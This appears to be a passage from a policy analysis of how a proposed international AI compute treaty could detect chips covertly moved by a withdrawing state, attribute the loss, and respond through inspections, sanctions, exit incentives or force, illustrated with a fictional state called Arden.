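Moving the chips and keeping them running requires people to drive lorries, install cooling and replace failed parts. Inspectors would do best to start with the people at the building the chips left, because the gate records list their names and shifts. They could interview guards, technicians and drivers separately and compare their accounts, then turn to chip repairers and companies that sell cooling and electrical equipment.

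*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, including interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence work. It classes satellite images as a less robust supplement. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Interviews fail if staff can lie convincingly, and whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

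The formula for sampling the register also applies to people who might report a project. If each of the *n* people who know about it has a probability *q* of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 0.5 per cent, a project with 50 people has a 22 per cent chance of exposure in a year, and one with 500 people has a 92 per cent chance. A site with 1,000 chips may need only a few dozen people, so it is much easier to keep secret than a frontier-scale project. The formula assumes that people decide independently, but strict vetting or fear of punishment would make everyone less likely to talk.

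To raise *q*, the MIRI draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. American law has precedents for this. An act of 1949 allowed the admission of up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and an act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet and Baltic scientists. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but warn that governments may see this as paying their citizens to betray them. If a state is withdrawing, the offer of asylum would have to remain open after the notice period, because an engineer who spoke up in the eleventh month might otherwise have nowhere to go once the period ended.

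### Training across many small sites

A state could also divide its chips among many buildings. In *distributed training*, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The sites then exchange and combine the changes they have calculated, so every copy learns from all the data.

When training is split between sites, exchanging changes to the model is the slow part. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 200 gigabytes. Sending a full set of changes would take about a minute over a link of 25 gigabits per second, and 27 minutes over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. In an ordinary data centre, the chips exchange changes every few seconds. Distributed methods make slow links usable by exchanging changes less often or compressing the data, but this usually makes training less efficient.

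The MIRI draft originally counted chips as one cluster if they shared a building, had links faster than 25 gigabits per second or worked together over a network. A cheat could have collected thousands of chips in sets small enough to stay off the register, and denied that the sets were connected if inspectors found one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this threat with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks. As a result, MIRI added a memory limit to the definition. The draft now requires registration of any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is low.

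MIRI calculates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks that the first count, whistleblowers and challenge inspections together make such a network highly unlikely to stay secret. Inspectors who found one site might also trace its traffic to the others, although private networks and decoy traffic would make this harder.

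That conclusion depends on the cheating state keeping every site below the treaty's size limit, so that each looks legal if inspectors find it. A state that has already taken chips from a declared facility has less reason to stay below the limit, because the chips are illegal wherever they are. It could put 10,000 of them in ten buildings instead of hundreds, and would need far fewer technicians. The cost estimates from MIRI's simulator also need practical tests, because it models networks larger than anyone has built.

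Splitting the chips makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more sites to find. Suppose inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of finding a single site with 10,000 chips. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding each of ten sites with 1,000 chips, their chance of finding at least one is 65 per cent, so the state gains nothing by splitting. For 100 sites with 100 chips each, the overall chance depends heavily on the chance assumed for each site. A 2 per cent chance per site gives 87 per cent overall, but a 0.5 per cent chance gives only 39 per cent.

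### Adding up several weak sources

No single source is likely to find 1,000 chips quickly, so inspectors would have to combine several. The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions. Each is the chance that a source would, within one month, produce a lead strong enough to justify an inspection if 1,000 chips were running at one hidden site.

| Source | Assumed chance of a usable lead in one month |
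|---|---|
| Satellites | 10% |
| Electricity data | 15% |
| Supplier records | 20% |
| Interviews | 15% |
| Whistleblowers | 20% |

If the sources are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failure:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.42

The combined chance of a lead is therefore 58 per cent in the first month.

But several sources could fail for the same reason. The last four all depend on people or companies inside the country, and an effective security service might control them all. This estimate assumes a 50 per cent chance that it does, in which case those four sources produce nothing. Otherwise, each has twice the chance shown in the table, so its average stays the same. Satellites have a 10 per cent chance either way. The combined chance in the first month is then 84 per cent if the security service lacks this control and 10 per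 cent if it has it, an average of 47 per cent.

| Months of searching | Independent sources | Shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 47% |
| 3 | 93% | 63% |
| 6 | 99% | 73% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives a benchmark of about 90 per cent for the IAEA's chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The search for the chips would pass that level in the third month if its sources were independent, but would not reach it within a year if they shared a cause of failure. For example, extra months add little if the state controls all the informants. Even these estimates overstate how much satellites help, because a building that looks ordinary in one month's images will probably look the same in later ones.

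If the chips are in storage, satellites and electricity data have no chance of finding them. The combined chance of detection in the first month falls to 46 per cent if the sources are independent and 37 per cent if they can all fail together. In the second case, the chance can never rise above 50 per cent, however long the search lasts, because every source fails if the government controls the people who know where the chips are.

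If satellites had a 50 per cent chance each month of finding a larger site with 10,000 running chips, the combined chance of detection after three months would be 94 per cent, even with the shared failure. Inspectors therefore gain more from adding a source that the host government cannot influence than from adding one that it can.

The first month after 1,000 chips go missing matters most. If inspectors took a month to notice the loss, they might have only two to six weeks before a prohibited training run finished. Under these assumptions, they would have a roughly even chance of getting a usable lead in that time.

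### Tracking chips or looking for data centres

These results support Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites are hard to find, that distributed training is advancing, and that chips are closer to the activity a treaty would regulate. They would still search for data centres, but they consider this less reliable than tracking chips.

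Koopmanschap and Barten think that as smaller clusters become dangerous, the first part of enforcement to fail will be the search for hidden sites, because small ones blend into the surrounding buildings. Inspectors can still watch known chips one by one and track new ones from the factory. If they track all new production, Koopmanschap and Barten think they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Covert relocation makes another search necessary, because inspectors no longer know where the moved chips are.

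The argument for spending money on tracking before a state gives notice of withdrawal is persuasive. Once chips have disappeared, inspectors can use tracking records to work out how many are missing and when they left, but not where they are. Without the capacity to search, inspectors would have no means of recovering the chips, even with excellent records.

### Could a covert project stay hidden?

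Published estimates mostly concern how many chips a covert project could obtain, not how long it could stay hidden. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made one for *Plan A*, its scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The project estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

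That range is 22,000 to 308,000 of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. The project also estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and visible data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The other 1.5 per cent would be about 330,000 H100-equivalents. If one state held them all, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in under three weeks.

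Using public records, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located buildings that hold only about 15 per cent of the total, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million and leave around a million unaccounted for. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could completely rule out a hidden one.

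MIRI is more confident of detection, partly because it is considering a much larger project. An operation with tens of thousands of sites needs a large workforce and a huge number of chips, unlike a single warehouse with 1,000 chips. The optimists and the sceptics could both be right if large projects are usually detected but small ones often are not.

They also disagree about how much doubt a treaty can tolerate. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, compares AI verification with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

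The article argues that better monitoring may not settle such disputes, because access that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets. An inspector searching military warehouses for chips would learn what else the army keeps there. Better AI analysis would reveal more from the same visit about both the missing chips and everything else. The article considers an agreement to declare large training runs, which is milder than the MIRI draft, but the problem would be worse in a search that can reach any building in the country.

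Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. A government could hide working clusters of 1,000 and 10,000 chips on its own territory and ask an independent team to find them, first with full access to utility records and then without it. The measured time to discovery would replace the assumed probabilities in the calculation above. Testing satellite programs on many more sites between 1 and 10 MW, and counting the false alarms, would show whether the limit is near 10,000 chips. Engineers could also run a large distributed training job openly and measure how many people it needs and how much traffic it creates.

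Smuggling cases could show which sources work if investigators recorded whether each case began with customs data, an informant, a journalist or a satellite image. Investigators would still not know how many smugglers had escaped notice, which is why Epoch AI puts a wide range around its assumption that a quarter of smuggling comes to light.

Loyalty would be the hardest thing to test in an exercise, because the engineers taking part know that nobody will imprison them for talking and have no patriotic reason to keep quiet. Secret nuclear programmes are a better guide to how people behave under those pressures, although historians can study only the ones that were exposed.

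## Deciding what happened and responding before the exit takes effect

While inspectors search for missing chips, governments have to decide why the chips are missing. The cause could be a typing mistake, a robbery, an evacuation during a fire or an order from the head of government. A response that suits one of these causes could be disastrous if the real cause is another.

### Four explanations for missing chips

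| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who could establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | The serial numbers turn up under another entry or in another declared building | Empty racks, or lorries on camera with no matching record | The technical body, by recounting |
| Private theft | Forced locks, unexplained payments to staff, chips on sale in several places | Nobody tries to sell the chips, or police refuse to share their files | National police, with inspectors present |
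| Authorised emergency transfer | Fire-service logs, a prompt list of serial numbers, chips ready to count at the stated destination | No independent trace of an emergency, or a destination that inspectors may not enter | The technical body |
| State decision to conceal | Military escorts, orders to staff, cooling equipment bought in advance | Quick access, and officials who help with the search | The Executive Council, using the technical body's evidence |

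A government that has hidden chips will offer one of the other three explanations. Theft is the most convenient, because a real theft would also leave the chips missing. Inspectors may therefore learn more from the government's behaviour than from the crime scene. A government that has been robbed wants its chips back, so it has a reason to share its police files. But refusing to share them doesn't prove guilt, since an innocent government may also fear that inspectors will pass on its secrets.

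Some cases will involve both private and state actors. For example, a company might hide its own chips while a minister deliberately ignores it. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for the covered clusters on its territory, so a state could be in breach even if thieves had built the hidden cluster. In that case, the state would owe the other members help in recovering the chips, but sanctions would be hard to justify.

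A 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice shows how a judge might handle this. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court could not establish who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. It also accepted that a state with no access to another's territory may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no reasonable doubt.

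### How much proof each response needs

The draft allows a challenge inspection based on "credible information" and Protective Actions, which include military force, based on "credible evidence". It defines neither term, so a government could claim that the same informant's report justified either an inspection or an airstrike.

A treaty could instead require stronger proof for harsher responses. An unexplained discrepancy would be enough for an inspection. Governments could suspend chip deliveries only if they thought concealment more likely than not, and they would need clear evidence from several independent sources to impose sanctions. They would need evidence that the chips were at a particular site and doing prohibited work before using force.

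A worked example shows how far apart these standards are. Suppose inspectors begin by giving clerical error a probability of 50 per cent, theft 15, an emergency transfer 15 and state concealment 20. The government then refuses to let them into a depot. They judge that it would refuse 80 per cent of the time if it were hiding chips, 20 per cent after an emergency transfer and 10 per cent in the other two cases. The probability of concealment becomes:

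(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.63

The refusal would justify suspending deliveries under this scale. If inspectors then discovered that a ministry had bought several megawatts of cooling equipment for a disused factory, and judged this five times as likely under concealment as otherwise, the probability of concealment would rise to 89 per cent. There would still be about one chance in nine that the government is innocent. The starting figures are assumptions, and a hostile intelligence service would choose ones less favourable to the government.

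The draft leaves the verdict to the Council, where one member can block it. The treaty could instead let its technical body publish what it believes happened, and leave the consequences to the Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made a similar change after Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end an investigation into who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The next year, OPCW members voted to let the organisation's own staff name the perpetrators. In 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force was responsible for three attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. That penalty was mild, but no single government could suppress the finding.

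### The draft's timetable

The Article XI process starts when one member notifies another of a concern and informs the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues based this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer, and they think even five days may be too long.

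If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining member may take the matter to the Council. The Council can ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and consider a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The drafters hope the procedure is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone, but they set no deadline for the Council's part.

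### A fictional case

Suppose a state called Arden has a million declared H100s and no seat on the Council. It gives notice of withdrawal, and its obligations end on day 365. On day 80, a fire breaks out at one of its data centres. The operator uses the emergency exception to send 20,000 chips, about 50 lorry-loads, to another declared facility. Inspectors finish counting them there on day 100 and find only 15,000.

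Five thousand H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, so Arden would spend nearly all of its breakout time installing them. In the fast case, a second site is already prepared and installation takes four weeks, so the run ends on day 110. In the slow case, the site needs six months of work and the run ends on day 264.

| Day | Event or decision | Time left, fast | Time left, slow |
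|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | The chips leave | 30 days | 184 days |
| 100 | Inspectors find 5,000 missing | 10 days | 164 days |
| 101 | A member files a concern | 9 days | 163 days |
| 102 | Arden must acknowledge it | 8 days | 162 days |
| 106 | Arden must explain | 4 days | 158 days |
| 114 | The Council approves an inspection | 4 days too late | 150 days |
| 115 | Arden must grant access | 5 days too late | 149 days |
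| 130 | The Council rules on the violation | 20 days too late | 134 days |
| 190 | Sanctions begin to hurt | 80 days too late | 74 days |
| 335 | Last day to start a 30-day removal of Arden's declared chips | 225 days too late | 71 days too late |
| 365 | Withdrawal takes effect | 255 days too late | 101 days too late |

The dates for the Council's decisions and the effect of sanctions are assumptions. In this version of events, Arden says on day 106 that thieves took 13 lorries on the road. Inspectors enter a haulage depot on day 115 and find empty server cases with the right serial numbers. That rules out a clerical error, but thieves and soldiers would both have had reason to discard the cases. The Council must decide on day 130 without knowing which group was responsible.

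Under the fast assumption, the procedure fails even though Arden meets every deadline. But the draft lets a member request a challenge inspection without waiting for the accused state's explanation. If the Council approved one on day 101, inspectors could enter the depot on day 102, 13 days earlier. Counting the chips within two days of their arrival would save more time, because inspectors would discover the loss on day 82 instead of day 100. If Arden had a seat on the Council, it could block both the inspection and the ruling.

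Further action would still be worthwhile after a missed deadline. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the draft's limit, so Arden's first illegal model might be no better than models that anyone can download. The danger grows as the chips keep running. Between day 108 and day 365 they could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Finding and stopping them on day 200 would prevent nearly two-thirds of that computation.

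### What each response could achieve

More inspections are the only response here meant mainly to find the missing chips. They would also protect the 995,000 chips still in Arden's custody, which matter more if Arden is planning a large breakout.

Suspending chip supply would barely affect the hidden cluster. At the 0.45 per cent annual failure rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, 5,000 chips would need about 23 replacements a year, which Arden could take from its own stock. The suspension would put pressure on Arden's companies by cutting them off from new hardware. Other members could also stop those companies from renting chips abroad. The draft mentions a ban on remote access as an option but does not impose one, even for states outside the treaty.

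A stronger step would be to switch off the chips still in declared facilities, as the draft already requires when inspectors cannot verify their use. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, so a shutdown is reliable even when other monitoring fails. But Arden's operators would have to obey an order their government opposes, and the hidden chips would keep running.

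Sanctions such as trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans can give Arden a reason to reveal where its chips are, although they cannot disable the chips. Scher and colleagues note that the UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. North Korea continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Sanctions aimed at particular companies might work faster, because a supplier of transformers or cooling equipment may care more about its export markets than about Arden's AI project.

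A referral to the UN Security Council could make sanctions binding on every country, but *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes how veto holders can shield themselves or their allies from referral and sanctions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Referral is therefore a realistic threat against Arden only if no permanent member protects it.

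Article XII then permits cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar set of escalating measures against rivals outside any treaty, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Its precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

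The saboteurs in those cases knew what they were attacking, as did Iran in a recent attack on data centres. Its drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes interrupted the power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Brookings adds that destroying transformers, generators or cooling equipment can put a large cluster out of action. These methods don't help against 5,000 chips in an unknown building, and a careful government would also keep the chips off the internet.

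Other governments could bomb Arden's declared facilities instead. That would destroy most of its computing capacity but not the hidden chips, and it would probably end inspections. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British bombing of December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. Attacking the electricity grid might stop the hidden cluster for a while, but it would harm millions of people and be hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement that force be "necessary and proportionate".

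### Why penalties weigh less on a state that is leaving

A government considering relocation can compare it with leaving openly. Let *G* be the value of keeping the chips, *C* the cost if others catch it, *p* the chance that they do, and *B* the benefit of an orderly exit. If being caught also means losing the chips, hiding them is worth more than an orderly exit when:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *C* > *B*

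The chance of detection must therefore be at least (*G* − *B*) ÷ (*G* + *C*) to deter the government. The values below are illustrative.

| Situation | *G* | *C* | *B* | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member that intends to stay | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Member that is leaving | 100 | 50 | 0 | 67% |
| Leaving, with a reward for an orderly exit | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
| Leaving, with triple the penalty and no reward | 100 | 150 | 0 | 40% |

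A departing state has less to lose because it is about to give up many of the benefits that others could take away. It will lose its easy access to chips and any vote in the treaty's institutions, and it has already accepted some damage to its reputation. According to Finke, reputation is worth most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A government that expects superintelligence to make it self-sufficient may not care what its trading partners think.

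Under the earlier pessimistic assumptions for a search for 1,000 chips, inspectors had a 47 per cent chance of a usable lead in one month and 63 per cent in three. Either would exceed the 40 per cent needed to deter a state offered a good exit, but not the 67 per cent needed to deter one offered nothing. Because a lead is weaker than proof, the real margin above 40 per cent is smaller.

The formula has a serious weakness. If other governments prove that Arden hid 5,000 chips but never locate them, Arden bears the penalty but keeps the gain, so hiding them is worth *G* − *p* × *C*. With a gain of 100, a penalty of 50 and an exit reward of 40, hiding is worth 50 to Arden even if detection is certain, which is more than the reward. Only a larger penalty or a larger reward would then deter it.

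Larger penalties help only if Arden expects the others to impose them. If it thinks they are only 50% likely to act, it will treat a penalty of 50 as one of 25.

### Making an orderly exit worthwhile

MIRI proposes attracting states to the treaty by offering them access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters and giving poorer countries technical help. Members could extend similar benefits to a state that has accounted for all its chips when it leaves. Its hospitals and companies could keep using existing AI models hosted abroad, and its government could receive compensation for the chips it gave up.

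A state that fears attack may value security more than money. Other members could promise not to attack its sealed facilities and agree to treat the technical body's final certificate as a defence against later accusations. Article XV suggests such a bargain when it says that cooperation helps everyone avoid using Article XII, but it contains no promise to the departing state. An easy way to rejoin the treaty would also help, particularly if the state's next government might want to do so.

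These benefits should arrive in instalments after the exit, because a government that received everything on the day it left would have little reason to keep its chips where inspectors could verify them. They also have to be worth less than membership, or they would encourage other states to leave.

A short amnesty could help in cases like Arden's. If Arden returned all 5,000 chips within ten days of the discovery, the other members could treat the episode as a late transfer report. Some guilty governments would escape punishment, but recovering the chips on day 110 seems better than punishing Arden on day 190. A state might also hide chips knowing that it could return them if caught. The treaty could limit this by allowing each state only one amnesty.

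### The case for Article XII

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as many treaties do. They state it because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when governments know what to expect. They also expect leaders who understand the danger to use force whether or not the treaty mentions it, and writing it down lets the treaty set limits. A government that uses force must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seize territory or overthrow another government, and the Council reviews what it did.

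*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes a similar argument outside treaty design. It defends Mutually Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that no great power would stand by while a rival gained a decisive lead in AI, so each would threaten to sabotage projects that endangered its survival. If this is right, states would still carry out attacks if Article XII were removed, but without its rules.

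A country that waits to be attacked by a superintelligence may have no chance to respond. Those who think such a system would probably kill everyone could justify even a risky strike on a confirmed project.

### The case against it

The legal basis for responding with force is weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, when there is no other choice and no time to deliberate. A training run is not an armed attack, and nobody can say in advance whether it will produce a dangerous system. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, although Israel claimed self-defence.

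Members of a compute treaty would have agreed to Article XII beforehand, so they would have a better argument than Israel had. But the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. A state that had left could also argue that its consent ended with its membership, even though the draft of Article XII is written to cover former members.

Escalation is a greater danger if the target has nuclear weapons. Under the draft, members do not regard measured Protective Actions as provocative and do not retaliate, but no leader could rely on that during a missile attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines on AI, or how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. It also raises the question of whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if their systems supported a war effort.

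*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence requires all the important decision-makers to share some basic beliefs, and that some of them may not. But it argues that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and it cannot determine which risk is greater. The risk of escalation is therefore a strong objection to using Article XII, but it does not by itself show that the world would be safer without a treaty.

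Governments may also attack the wrong target. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. American investigators later found no stockpiles. The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden equipment in 1991, but that history made later evidence look stronger than it was. Governments would be prone to the same mistake when judging new evidence against a state already caught moving chips.

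The draft adds to this risk by treating unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption is sensible for setting penalties, because inspectors cannot know a developer's intent, but it is dangerous as a reason to start a war. An illegal training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP might be a company's attempt to improve a translation program.

The safeguards against using Article XII as a pretext are weaker than they look. Each state decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, so no one has to approve an attack in advance. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. At a minimum, the attacker should have no vote in that review and should have to give its evidence to the technical body.

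Critics of MAIM question whether sabotage would work at all. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists unclear red lines, limited visibility and difficult attribution among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes similar criticisms and questions whether sabotage could prevent a rival's progress. MIRI's draft treaty addresses some of these problems with numerical limits and inspected buildings. Covert relocation undermines much of this, because other governments can no longer see the chips they are threatening to destroy.

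In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney lists strikes on energy infrastructure among the methods that MAIM's supporters expect. Such strikes would be tempting if the chips were hidden, because power stations are easier to find. That is a reason to narrow Article XII so that it allows force only against a located site, with strong evidence of prohibited training under way, and excludes attacks on civilian power supplies. Force would be easier to defend within those limits. States that believe superintelligence is imminent would probably ignore them, but other states could then clearly identify the violation.

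### When suspicion starts a race

Other states' reaction to the missing chips might do more damage than the chips themselves. MIRI warns that if other states have their own chips and are not certain they can stop a forbidden project, they may abandon the treaty and join the race. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

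In Arden's case, the 5,000 missing chips would need more than three years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. A rival that restarted training with 100,000 of its declared chips could repeat the run in 58 days. The rival might restart because of the missing chips, and inspectors might later find that thieves had taken them. Other members would then face a confirmed violation by the rival instead of a suspected one by Arden.

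Uncertainty also strengthens the treaty's domestic opponents. War on the Rocks points out that they can use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance. If the accused state refuses in order to protect military secrets, its refusal looks like further evidence of guilt.

The agreement that War on the Rocks describes would have members decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and how to respond. For chips, members might agree that an unexplained loss of 1,000 H100-equivalents triggers immediate inspections and a halt to deliveries, and that no member may restart restricted training while the technical body is investigating. Leaders could then show their generals and voters an agreed response in the first week, when they know least about what happened. The rule could not stop a government determined to race, so the other members would need to keep inspecting one another's chips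 while searching for Arden's.
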